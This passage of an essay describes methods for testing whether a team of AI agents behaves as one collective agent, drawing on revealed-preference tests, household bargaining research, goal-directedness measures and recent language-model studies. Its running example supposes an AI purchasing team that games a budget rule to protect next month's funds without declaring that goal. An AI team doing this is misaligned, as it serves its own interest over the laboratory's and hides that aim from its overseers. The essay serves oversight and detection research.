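Even a powerful test can pass a group that isn't an agent. Suppose the planner always spends $5,000 on reagents and the buyer always spends $5,000 on filters, without ever communicating. Whatever the prices, this split of their combined $10,000 maximises the number of reagent boxes multiplied by the number of filter boxes, so the pair passes the test.

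Passing the test also doesn't show that the preferences concern anything beyond the purchases themselves. These two members would buy the same things even if every delivery were thrown away. To check, the manager could announce that another laboratory will donate all the filters needed next month. A team that cares about keeping the laboratory supplied should move its money to reagents, while two members following fixed habits will keep buying filters.

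Preferences that are consistent during a test may also change later. The manager could repeat the purchases a few weeks later and check whether the old and new choices satisfy GARP together. If each batch passes separately but the two fail together, that would suggest that the preferences had changed in between. A failure has other possible explanations, such as power shifting from one member to another between purchases.

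### Tests of language models

The usual experiment adapts one that economists run on people. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) ran a version of it on four models. Each model divided 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates and was told that only one account, chosen at random, would pay out. The rates changed over 25 rounds, which gave 25 different budgets.

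Andrews reports that in an early test, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 four types of budget task and found average efficiency indices above 0.997, higher than people achieve in comparable experiments. The tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects tests with more of both to be more demanding. He also reports Wen's 2025 finding that giving a model a specialist persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made it considerably less likely to satisfy GARP. This bears directly on teams because most designed teams assign such roles to their members.

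In more recent tests, the consistency of models' choices depends heavily on what the tester varies. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that several models choose among risky investments much as textbook rational agents would, but that economically irrelevant features also affect their choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two prices would equal what the person would pay to exchange one item for the other. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers.

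*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on pairs of short stories, each violating a different moral principle, and asked which violation was worse. Each model saw 12 sets of pairs. A single ranking of the principles fitted the model's majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets, but the choices followed a ranking at least 90% of the time in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the two stories changed the ranking, or the way the choices violated one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking in 10 of its 12 sets. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent than in normal use.

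When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, and the four rankings were nearly identical. But none of them matched the ranking from any individual set. This is the more relevant result for groups, because a manager who averages a team's purchases over many months could create an apparent group preference in the same way. The ants are different because a colony actually moves into one nest, so the consistency is in the moves themselves.

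As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a revealed-preference test of the joint choices of a language-model team. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores "collective rationality", and models do very well on it. But the score combines how efficiently copies of a model cooperate in games and how accurately a group answers questions. A group could score highly on both and still choose inconsistently, for example by picking A over B, B over C, and C over A.

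To be informative, a first test would need to compare the team's choices with others, including those of a single copy of the model making the whole purchase alone. Language models tend to converge when they talk to each other. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites evidence that they converge more strongly than people do, and that agents playing political roles drift back towards the model's own default views. A team could therefore be consistent only because its members have become alike. That paper, which concerns teams of simulated hospital stakeholders, measures agreement separately from whether each agent keeps its role's priorities. It also compares discussion with a mechanical averaging rule that uses no language model. The manager could do the same by having each member choose a bundle alone and averaging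 the three. If the average is as consistent as the team's choices, the members' interaction isn't what makes the team consistent.

### Repeated errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure incoherence in another sense. They ask how much of a system's error is the same every time and how much varies between attempts at the same task. With squared errors,

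error = bias² + variance,

where bias is the gap between the average result and the intended one. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the laboratory wants the purchasing team to spend $6,000, and the manager runs the same month many times.

| What the team spends | Bias² (millions) | Variance (millions) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $10,000 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
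| $10,000 half the time, $6,000 otherwise | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| $10,000 half the time, $2,000 otherwise | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The team in the top row looks as if it is pursuing the wrong goal, and the one in the bottom row looks merely erratic. GARP tests whether preferences form a cycle, not whether behavior varies between runs. A team that made exactly the same March and April purchases in every run would have no variance, but its preferences would still form a cycle.

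Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as coherent or less so on the hardest questions. From this they predict that when capable AI systems fail at complex tasks, they will seem more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

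Their experiments measure individual models, not teams whose members interact. The closest they come to studying groups is a survey in which people judged AI models, animals, well-known humans and human organisations. In every category, the entities that some participants rated as more intelligent were rated as more incoherent by other participants. The survey recorded people's impressions of organisations and did not measure how the organisations behaved.

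They also averaged up to 32 answers from one model, o4-mini, to the same question. Averaging *n* answers divided the variance by about *n* and did not change the bias. If four independent copies of the team in the middle row of the table each proposed an amount and the laboratory spent the average, the variance would fall from 4 to 1, and error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Adding more copies would reduce both further and make the group look more like an agent with a fixed, wrong goal, even though its members shared only a tendency to overspend.

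## Is it one agent, or several agents striking efficient bargains?

The two purchases in the previous section failed GARP, which shows that the team has no single set of preferences, but each agent may still have chosen well. Suppose the planner wants only reagents, the buyer wants only filters, and they split the $10,000, with the planner controlling 80% of it in March and 20% in April.

| Month | Planner's money | Price of reagents | Reagents bought | Buyer's money | Price of filters | Filters bought |
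|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8,000 | $2,000 | 4 boxes | $2,000 | $1,000 | 2 boxes |
| April | $2,000 | $1,000 | 2 boxes | $8,000 | $2,000 | 4 boxes |

These are the purchases that failed the test. Yet each member is consistent, because it always spends all its money on the one thing it wants. Both outcomes are also Pareto-efficient, since the planner could get more reagents only if the buyer gave up some filters.

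### Fixed and shifting weights

Economists describe an efficient bargain by giving each member a weight that reflects its bargaining power. With a weight of μ for the planner, the team picks the affordable purchases that maximise

μ*U*(planner) + (1 − μ)*U*(buyer).

Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025) explain in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* that any solution with positive weights is efficient. If the utility functions are concave, so that each extra box adds no more utility than the last, every efficient outcome is also a solution for some set of weights.

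If μ never changes, the weighted sum is itself a utility function, and the team behaves like a single agent that maximises it. In the pollution simulation, the countries that used the VCG rule were exact collective agents because they always gave every citizen's utility the same weight. If μ depends on prices, or on which member holds the money, the team maximises a different function whenever μ changes.

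For example, let each member's utility be the logarithm of the number of boxes it gets. The team then spends a fraction μ of its budget on reagents. With μ fixed at 0.5, it buys 2.5 boxes of reagents and 5 of filters in March, then 5 boxes of reagents and 2.5 of filters in April. Each bundle would have cost $12,500 in the other month, so the purchases pass GARP. If μ instead falls from 0.8 in March to 0.2 in April, the team makes the purchases in the table, which fail GARP.

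A single agent whose tastes changed between March and April could have made the same purchases. To tell the two explanations apart, a tester has to change who has power while keeping everything else the same.

### One maximiser without any bargain

Members can also settle on an inefficient outcome. The planner and buyer stuck with an out-of-date catalogue were in a Nash equilibrium, because neither could gain by switching alone, but both would have gained by switching together.

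Some groups in this position still look like a single maximiser. Krishnamurthy discusses potential games, in which one function, the potential, rises whenever a member gains by changing its own choice. If the potential is smooth and strictly concave, the game's only equilibrium is the point where the potential is highest.

A group can behave like one agent even if its members neither share a goal nor strike a bargain. Suppose two agents send *x* and *y* queries to a shared database that slows down as traffic grows, and each query is worth 12 − *x* − *y* to the agent that sends it. In equilibrium each agent sends 4 queries and gets a utility of 16, although both would get 18 if they sent 3 each. The equilibrium maximises 12(*x* + *y*) − *x*² − *y*² − *xy*, so an observer could predict the agents' behaviour perfectly by treating them as one agent with this utility function.

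### What happened when mothers received the money

Economists have asked the same question about households. If a couple acts as one agent, its purchases should depend on its total income, not on which partner receives it. Economists call this prediction income pooling.

The prediction is hard to test because most income depends on the couple's own choices. A woman who works longer hours earns more, but she may also need more work clothes and childcare. In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997) therefore used a UK reform that transferred a substantial child allowance from husbands to wives in the late 1970s. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. Married couples without children, who didn't receive the allowance, showed no similar shift, so a general change in prices or fashion is an unlikely explanation.

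The reform changed the form and name of the payment as well as its recipient. A mother might spend "child benefit" on her children because of its name. But the name doesn't explain the extra spending on women's clothing. Later evidence about children is less clear, since some parents tended to spend increases in the benefit on goods for adults.

In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found a similar pattern in Canadian couples without children. How much a couple spent on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's lifetime wealth. The researchers' method assumes that couples bargain efficiently.

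*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) uses a series of Canadian spending surveys to test whether couples act as one agent and whether they bargain efficiently. One of its tests uses a symmetry that any single maximiser must satisfy. Suppose the price of reagents rises slightly and the buyer receives just enough extra money to stay equally well off. The resulting change in filter purchases must equal the change in reagent purchases when filters rise in price by the same amount and the buyer is again compensated.

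If two people bargain efficiently, a price change can also shift their relative power, which breaks the symmetry. But their relative power is a single number, so it can break the symmetry only in a restricted way, and the data could still contradict the bargaining theory.

| Prediction | One-person households | Two-person households |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, as for a single maximiser | Not rejected | Rejected |
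| Income pooling | Does not apply | Rejected |
| The weaker conditions for an efficient bargain | Not tested | Not rejected |

This result is much more convincing because the symmetry test did not fail for people living alone. If it had, the survey or the statistical model might have been at fault.

The evidence for efficiency is weaker than the evidence against a single maximiser, because a test that rarely detects inefficiency may fail to reject efficiency even when it is false. Efficiency also fails in some households. In 1994 the economist Christopher Udry reported that farming families in Burkina Faso used inputs less intensively on women's plots than on comparable men's plots. Such a family could have grown more in total and left everyone better off by moving some inputs to the women's plots.

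### A consistency test for bargains

The symmetry test requires a statistical model of how spending responds to prices. *The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (Cherchye, de Rock and Vermeulen, 2011) provides a test that works directly on a list of purchases, as GARP does for one buyer. In the version Krishnamurthy presents, where members care only about their own share of the goods, a group's purchases fit an efficient bargain with shifting weights if and only if they can be divided among the members so that every member's share satisfies GARP.

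The tester needs the prices and the group's total purchases. Any information about who got what also helps, even a minimum such as "the planner used at least two of the four boxes". Cherchye and colleagues also cover goods that everyone uses at once, such as heating in a home.

A computer has to search over all possible divisions and, for each member and each ordered pair of months, decide whether the member's share in one month counts as revealed preferred to its share in the other. Three members and ten months give 270 yes-or-no decisions. These decisions make the problem a mixed-integer linear programme, which can take far longer to solve than an ordinary linear programme.

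The test is easy to pass when the tester knows only the group's total purchases. Snow and Krishnamurthy note that a single observation always fits an efficient bargain, because one member could have had all the power. By the same reasoning, any three months of purchases fit an efficient bargain among three members, since the planner could get everything in the first month, the buyer in the second and the checker in the third. Each member's preferences then have to account for only one month's purchases, so they can't be inconsistent.

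Recording more purchases at the same prices doesn't necessarily help. Ten random purchases at the March prices and ten at the April prices almost always fail GARP, but they always pass the collective test if the team has at least two members. The tester can attribute every March purchase to the planner and every April purchase to the buyer, and purchases made with the same budget at the same prices can't contradict each other. A manager therefore needs more varied prices, or records of what each member got.

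In *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022), Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler tried the test on simulated data. Three agents chose quantities of two goods over ten periods with random prices. The observer knew the totals and between 10% and 100% of what each agent had received. A group that maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities passed. When agents instead chose quantities at random, 95 of 100 groups failed.

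### What the detectors detect

If the tester knows exactly what each member bought, the tester does not need to search over divisions. Each member's purchases must satisfy Afriat's inequalities from the previous section, with a utility *u* and a value of money λ for each month. A linear programme can check this quickly. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023) use it in *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* to detect coordination, which they define as Pareto-efficient behaviour under a shared limit.

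However, these inequalities don't connect one member to another. Suppose a planner in one laboratory and a buyer in another each spend their own budget consistently at the same prices, without knowing that the other exists. Together they pass, and the result is mathematically correct. When members face the same prices and care only about their own purchases, no trade would benefit both, so the outcome is efficient without any bargaining. But a pass is then evidence that each member is consistent, not that the members coordinate in the ordinary sense.

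A pass also doesn't show that the weights are fixed. With fixed weights, the team would value an extra dollar equally whichever member received it. Once the tester has multiplied each member's utility by its weight, a single value of λ per month must therefore fit every member's purchases. No such values fit the March and April purchases, because the planner's require λ to be at least twice as large in April as in March, while the buyer's require it to be at least twice as large in March as in April.

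Snow and Krishnamurthy state their theorem for fixed weights, but their inequalities allow each member its own λ. The March and April purchases satisfy those inequalities, although no fixed weights could produce them. So the linear programme tests for a bargain with shifting weights, as Snow and colleagues described it in 2022. The manager can test for a single maximiser by requiring a common λ or, more simply, by applying GARP to the team's total purchases.

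### Allowing for noise

Purchase records contain errors, and even a small one can make a consistent member look inconsistent. Snow and Krishnamurthy handle this in three steps.

1. For each member, find the smallest allowance, in money, that would make its recorded purchases satisfy the inequalities. Take the largest allowance any member needs.
2. Simulate the recording errors many times (500 in their examples). Each time, note the largest apparent inconsistency that the errors alone could cause.
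3. Calculate the share of simulations in which this is larger than the allowance. Reject efficiency if the share is below a chosen threshold, such as 5%.

The manager can use the same calculation to treat a team as one buyer. The March and April purchases then require an allowance of $2,000. If recording errors exceeded $2,000 in 30% of simulations, the manager couldn't reject the hypothesis that the team has one set of preferences.

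If the assumed errors are realistic, the test wrongly rejects an efficient group no more often than the threshold allows, but it does not limit how often an inefficient group passes. Coordination is the null hypothesis, so poor records make it harder to rule out. A pass on noisy data therefore does not establish that the agents are colluding.

In the 2023 simulations, efficient groups scored higher than groups that chose at random. But the efficient groups' score approached zero as the noise did, so the detector would reject them. Snow and Krishnamurthy found this counterintuitive and left it for further study. Their guarantee rules out this result, so numerical error is a likely cause.

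*Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) reports 300 simulations in which the problem doesn't appear. The efficient groups' score stayed at 1 at every noise level tested. The random groups' score rose with noise, so more of them would pass at higher noise levels. Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest a threshold close to 1 when noise is low, which would exclude most random groups. But with a threshold of 0.95, the guarantee only limits wrongful rejections to at most 95% of efficient groups, so the tester would be relying on the simulations instead.

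In all these simulations, the uncoordinated agents chose at random. A harder comparison would use agents that each have consistent preferences but ignore one another. The detector would accept them, as the example of the two laboratories shows.

### Moving control within an AI team

The child benefit reform suggests a more direct experiment for AI teams. The manager keeps the total budget, the prices and the laboratory's needs the same, and changes only which member controls the money. In some runs the planner has $8,000 and the buyer has $2,000, and in others the amounts are swapped. Unlike a government, the manager can assign the split at random, use fresh copies of the team for each run, and repeat the experiment as often as necessary.

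The experiment needs a few precautions.

- Either member must be able to buy anything and to transfer money to the other. If the planner's account works only for reagents, moving money will change the purchases whatever the members want.
- Both members need the same information. Otherwise the buyer may choose differently just because it doesn't know what the planner knows about the laboratory's needs.
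- Some runs should change only the names of the accounts. Language models can react to wording, so these runs show how much of the effect comes from the announcement.
- The manager should decide in advance how large a change matters. If spending on reagents has a standard deviation of $1,500 between identical runs, it takes about 36 runs of each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a $1,000 difference.

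The manager should also vary who makes the final decision without changing who controls the money, because a member who controls an account may have little influence if another member can overrule them. For example, the planner could approve the combined order in some runs and the buyer in others.

| What happens to purchases | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| They don't change when either the money or the final decision moves | One set of preferences, fixed weights, or habit |
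| They move towards what the new holder of the money wants | Different goals, with weights that depend on who holds the money |
| They change only when the final decision moves | Whoever decides last directs the team |
| They change just as much when only the account names change | The members are reacting to wording |

An unchanged result has several other possible explanations. Copies of one model may have the same goals, so it makes no difference which copy is in charge. The checker may be directing the other agents regardless of which one holds the money. The team may also be acting out of habit, which the manager can test by changing the budget rule as well. A team with one goal should respond to the rule change but not to the transfer, while a team acting out of habit should respond to neither.

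If purchases depend on which member holds the money, the manager can then check whether the bargain is efficient by testing each member alone to learn its preferences and looking for trades that the team missed. If the planner has spare filters and the buyer has spare reagents, and each could use what the other has, the team isn't bargaining efficiently.

Efficient bargaining can also be tested without knowing what each member wants. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) study how to do this when prices never change, using factors that affect only the members' power, in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*. If a two-member team bargains efficiently, who controls the money and who makes the final decision can affect purchases only by changing a single number, the members' relative power. Small changes in either factor should therefore shift spending in the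 same proportions.

For example, suppose giving the buyer more money raises spending on filters by $600 and cuts spending on reagents by $400 and gloves by $200. If giving the buyer the final decision raises spending on filters by $300, it should cut reagents by $200 and gloves by $100. If it cuts gloves by $250 instead, the two members aren't striking efficient bargains with stable preferences. The check needs at least three kinds of supplies, because with only two, spending on one always falls by as much as spending on the other rises. A three-member team requires three ways of shifting power and at least four kinds of supplies.

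The answer may also depend on which choices the manager looks at. The team might buy more reagents when the planner holds the money. But whoever holds the money, it might spend $10,000 in total under the present budget rule and nothing when unspent money carries over. The team would then be bargaining over what to buy while acting as one agent to protect its budget. A manager who tested only the mix of supplies would conclude that the team had no common goal and miss its shared goal of protecting the budget, which the experiment was meant to find.

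## Does the group keep to its goal when its members or circumstances change?

Suppose the purchasing team's main supplier closes in the last week of the month, with $3,000 of the budget unspent. A team that protects its budget will look for another way to spend the money, while a team that places the same bulk order every month will leave the $3,000 in the account. A tester can learn more by deliberately causing a few such disturbances than by watching the team through many ordinary months.

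In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), Philip Pettit argues that an agent must keep up its pattern of behaviour through both changes in its situation and changes within itself. In a group, internal changes include members leaving, joining or changing their minds. A purchasing team might find new suppliers whenever an old one closes, but stop keeping to its budget as soon as the laboratory replaces the planner. It would then be more plausible to attribute the goal of staying within budget to the planner than to the team.

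### Persistence and plasticity

*Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) proposes two measures of how well something keeps to a goal when its situation changes. Persistence is its tendency to head back towards the goal after a disturbance. Plasticity is its ability to find an efficient path to the goal from different starting distances.

Persistence is

P = (*G*/*N* − *R*)/(1 − *R*),

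where *G* of the *N* moves go towards the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so by chance. P is 1 if every move goes towards the goal and 0 if the moves are no better than random. *R* depends on the surroundings. On a grid, half the possible moves from an open square usually lead closer to the goal, but in a corner they may all do so. *R* is then 1 and persistence is undefined.

Plasticity is 1/*S*, where *S* is the extra path length per extra unit of starting distance. Something that always goes straight to its goal has a plasticity of 1.

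Lee and McShea first applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria swimming towards a chemical that attracts them. Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, so only about 52% of moves went towards the chemical. Each extra unit of starting distance added 1.4 units of path to one finish line and 2.0 to another, so plasticity was 0.71 and 0.50. These figures may be too high, because the study counted only bacteria that reached the line during filming, and slow ones that started far away were the most likely to be missed.

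They also asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by touch, 40 times. Persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances and was higher where the person could feel the heat. Plasticity was only 0.18, because each extra unit of distance added 5.7 steps. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components. They don't conclude that bacteria are more plastic than people, because the tasks were so different.

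The manager could use both measures under the budget rule that penalises missing a $6,000 target. Suppose the team can place or cancel orders of $500 each, and the manager disturbs it by cancelling several. If 40 of the team's next 50 moves bring spending closer to $6,000, and half would do so by chance, persistence is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the team takes 3 moves to close a gap of two orders and 12 to close a gap of eight, each extra order adds 1.5 moves, so plasticity is 1/1.5 = 0.67. The present rule would be much less informative if the team couldn't cancel orders, because every order, even a random one, would bring spending closer to $10,000. The persistence formula would then divide by zero.

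The tester has to know the goal already, and a high score doesn't prove that the system has one. A ball in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom after every push. The philosopher Ernest Nagel's answer, as Lee and McShea describe it, is that the ball has no parts that respond to one another to correct the deviation. Lee and McShea's own measures can't be used to check this, because they treat whatever is moving as a stable unit and ignore interactions. To test a group, the tester also has to disturb its members.

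### Pettit's dilemma

Pettit argues that, in practice, watching how a group deals with its surroundings is never enough to show that it is an agent. Buyers wanting bargains and sellers wanting profits are enough to explain why a market's prices settle down after every upset, so we don't need to credit the market with a goal, even if it looks purposeful. Similarly, traffic may look as if it is trying to block an ambulance when the drivers are only trying to get home.

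Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to show that the group is an agent. If the members' own aims explain the pattern, there is no reason to bring in a group agent. If they don't, the pattern could still be a coincidence, so we also need evidence that the members are committed to what someone says in the group's name.

On this view, a group agent needs something like a spokesperson, and members who act consistently with what the spokesperson says. Such a group can make promises and sign contracts, as a person can. In a 2023 paper, Pettit lists five elements of group agency: flexible pursuit of purposes, the acquiescence of individuals, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

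The first half of the dilemma is a weaker objection to collective agents as defined here. For example, the aims of an actor-critic learner's two parts fully explain its behaviour, but a one-agent model still predicts that behaviour exactly.

The spokesperson criterion fits companies better than AI teams. A team could protect its budget for years without any member mentioning it, and safety researchers most want to detect this case. Language models also readily write mission statements, so the members may not treat a declared goal as binding. The manager can test a declaration by changing the spending plan in the shared file from $10,000 to $7,000 and giving no other instruction. If the members adjust their orders to fit the new plan, and object when one of them doesn't, the plan has the kind of authority Pettit has in mind.

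### Six ways to disturb an AI team

The manager can copy an AI team, replace or re-instruct its members, and read their messages, whereas nobody can rerun a city's rush hour with different drivers. Behavioural evidence about AI teams is therefore much stronger than Pettit's examples suggest. The table shows what four kinds of purchasing team would probably do. The independent members follow separate habits. The copies of one model share a habit or concern from training but take no account of each other. In the directed team, the planner coordinates and the others obey.

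| Disturbance | One agent | Independent members | Copies of one model | Directed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the goal by changing the budget rule | Spending moves to the new best amount | Habits continue | All react alike, or none does | Spending changes once the planner knows |
| Block the usual route by closing the main supplier | Members find another way to spend the money | Spending falls | All may try the same alternative at once | The planner gives new orders |
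| Replace a member with a different model | The others make up the difference | Only that member's part changes | The pattern fades as more copies go | Little changes unless the planner goes |
| Secretly tell the buyer to save money | The others offset the savings | Spending falls by what the buyer saves | Spending falls by what the buyer saves | The planner overrules the buyer |
| Cut the link between two members | Information takes another route if there is one | No change | No change | A member cut off from the planner falls back on old orders |
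| Remove the coordinator | Another member takes over | No change, apart from the lost work | No change, apart from the lost work | The pattern stops |

No single row is conclusive. For example, the result in the first row could come from one agent or from three copies that have each learned to care about budgets. The secret instruction distinguishes these cases, because only a team acting as one agent would offset it. Moving control of the money between members, described in the previous section, is another disturbance of this kind.

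The last row can be misleading if the designers have planned for failures. In *MA-Mesh* (2026), a coordinating model writes rules in advance for replacing agents that fail. A directed team with such rules could survive the loss of its coordinator without having a goal of its own. The team's layout also affects its resilience. *ResMAS* (2026) disturbed teams by giving each agent a fixed chance of answering at random in every round, and found a hierarchical layout more resilient than a centralised one with the same instructions.

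These experiments measure task success, which can change for reasons unrelated to the group's goal. *Agents that Matter* (2026) reports that removing the agent it ranked first improved success in 83% of settings, by 6.4 points on average. The manager should therefore record whether the team still works toward the suspected goal, not only whether it does the task well.

### Compensation or slack?

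When a team survives the loss of a member, the others may have adjusted, or the team may have had more capacity than it needed. *Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to separate the two with an example in which two agents have to cover two landmarks and a slow agent replaces a fast one. The team's score drops even if the remaining agent carries on as before. If that agent moves to the fast one's landmark, the resulting gain comes from its response to the replacement.

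The manager can make the same comparison with scripts after replacing a member. Suppose the team normally spends $10,000, and the manager replaces the buyer with a thriftier model. Spending falls to $7,000 when scripts follow the planner's and checker's old policies, but settles at $9,400 with the real planner and checker, so they have made up $2,400 of the $3,000 shortfall, or 80%. The manager should choose at random which member to replace and when, because if the team's own behaviour prompted the replacement, it would be hard to tell which later changes the replacement caused.

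Compensation doesn't show what the team's goal is. Members might restore spending to $10,000 out of habit, much as the ball returns to the bottom of the bowl. To check, the manager can replace the buyer and announce the $6,000 target at the same time. If the remaining members want money next month, they should steer spending towards $6,000.

Failure to compensate is also ambiguous, because the members may not have updated their plans yet. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* that language-model agents frequently continue with outdated plans long after a partner has visibly changed what it is doing. They measure how often an agent that has correctly identified its partner's new behaviour still chooses an action that doesn't fit that behaviour. The manager could similarly ask the planner what the new buyer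 is doing and check whether the planner's lists reflect the answer.

Replacing a member can temporarily lower a team's performance. *TeamTR* (2026) trained a team of three language models and then replaced the smallest with a newer, larger one. The team's score on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately fell by 18%, then gradually recovered as training continued. Preparing the new model on 500 sample situations beforehand largely prevented the drop. Without such preparation, an observer might mistake a mismatch in working methods for the loss of a common goal. The recovery came from further training, so it isn't evidence that a team in use would recover without it.

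The opposite error is possible if the newcomer inherits its predecessor's records. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies agents whose underlying model changes between tasks while the history of earlier tasks carries over, either in full, with the old reasoning removed, or as a summary. A new buyer that reads six months of end-of-month orders may continue the pattern. The manager should therefore give some newcomers the full history and others only the facts they need for the job. If the pattern survives only with the full history, it depends on the records. The group could still be an agent, since a firm's files also outlast its staff, but the records would be the place to intervene.

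### Keeping the difficulty equal

A disturbance may also make the task harder, so a capable team may fail even if it is still pursuing its goal. Arghal and colleagues avoided this problem in their grid experiments with a single language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They changed each grid in four ways that left the shortest path the same length: reflecting it, rotating it by 90 degrees, transposing it, and swapping the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to how often the model reached the goal or how many of its moves were optimal. The differences were also small, so the lack of significance is probably not due to too little data.

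In another test, a locked door stood between the model and the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. But an irrelevant object could still influence its route. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

Switching the purchasing team between a rule that rewards spending nothing and one that rewards spending $10,000 would change the difficulty of the task as well as the location of the goal, because spending nothing is easier. A better design keeps the difficulty equal by giving the team two similar accounts. In some runs next month's budget equals spending from account A, and in others it equals spending from account B. A team that wants money next month should move its orders to whichever account sets the budget, and the work is the same for either account.

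The rough map that Arghal and colleagues recovered from the model's internal activity may help explain its mistakes. On average, about 58% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But the evidence is mixed, because the model's moves were optimal about 87% of the time on the real grid and only 82.5% of the time on the reconstructed one. The reconstruction was therefore at best a rough version of what the model was using.

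Reading information from a system also doesn't show that the information controls its behaviour. When Arghal and colleagues replaced the activity in one layer of the model with activity produced on a grid where the start or goal had moved, the model's choice never changed in 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer did change it.

If the purchasing team ignores a new budget rule and its shared notes still describe the old one, the team may be pursuing the same goal with outdated information. If spending still doesn't change after the manager corrects the notes, the members may not be using them, or each may have its own copy of the old rule in its context. Correcting all the copies at once would distinguish between these two explanations.

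### When every member is the same model

Replacing a member with another copy of the same model changes nothing, so it can't test whether the team keeps to its goal when its members change. But many experiments use identical members. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for example, covers five models, but each team runs entirely on one of them.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) show that a team's shared habit can easily be mistaken for a common goal. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. Each round, every player can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the pool ends up below 120 units, there is a probability *p* that they all lose whatever they have left. Reaching the target exactly leaves an average of 20 units per player, while contributing nothing leaves each player with an expected 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does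 best, on average, by reaching the target when *p* is above ½ and contributing nothing when it is below.

Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, and almost every copy paid exactly 2 units in every round. At a risk of 90%, a single agent controlling all six players would do the same. But the copies also did this when there was no risk, and at a risk of 10%, when paying nothing would have left them with an average of 36 units each instead of 20.

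The table shows the average payment per player, out of 40, when the instructions did not include words such as "climate" and "disaster". In the last three columns, players were also told that only their own cash mattered.

| Model | No risk | No risk, told that only cash matters | 10% risk, told the same | 90% risk, told the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
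| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Extreme caution could explain why a player pays when the risk is 10%, but not why a player pays when there is no risk and the payment protects nobody. The zero-risk case is therefore the most useful, and tests of any group should include a condition in which the suspected goal gives no reason to act.

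The models responded to how full the pool was, but hardly at all to the level of risk, which affected whether the pool was worth filling. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini usually stopped paying once the pool was full, which might suggest that they were tracking a common project. Huynh and colleagues found that a simple rule, "pay 2 until the outcome is settled, then nothing", correctly predicted 99% of Gemini's moves and 86% of Claude's. When they fitted a more flexible rule to each model's moves, leaving out the level of risk reduced its accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

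Huynh and colleagues also tried replacing one member. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen3-235B player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, mainly because Qwen tends to pay nothing in the last round. Groups of Claude or Grok players coped with the same newcomer, but they usually paid more than necessary, so their surplus covered the shortfall without any adjustment to the newcomer. The Gemini result is weaker evidence against coherence than it seems, because everyone pays at the same time. The other five couldn't anticipate the missing payment, and a single agent controlling all five might have failed too. A series of games with the same newcomer would be a fairer test, because the others could learn to pay extra in advance.

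Copies can also fail together because they reason alike. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped its last payment only 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when the others could fill the pool without it. In all-Luna groups, too many copies then skipped at once. Groups that were exactly on schedule after nine rounds reached the target in 92% of 99 games, while those ahead of schedule reached it in only 27% of 26 games. A single agent controlling all six players would not have this problem. The manager could test the purchasing team for this weakness by leaving one last $500 order that any member could place, and checking whether the members place it once, three times or not at all.

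## Do the members carry information together that none carries alone?

Suppose the purchasing team places an order only when the planner and the checker both approve it. The planner's votes alone help an observer predict which orders go through, but both members' votes predict them perfectly. Some of this information is available only from the two votes together. Information theorists call this part synergy, and some researchers look for it in the records of AI teams as evidence that a team is more than a collection of separate agents. As with GARP, researchers can use this method without specifying a candidate goal.

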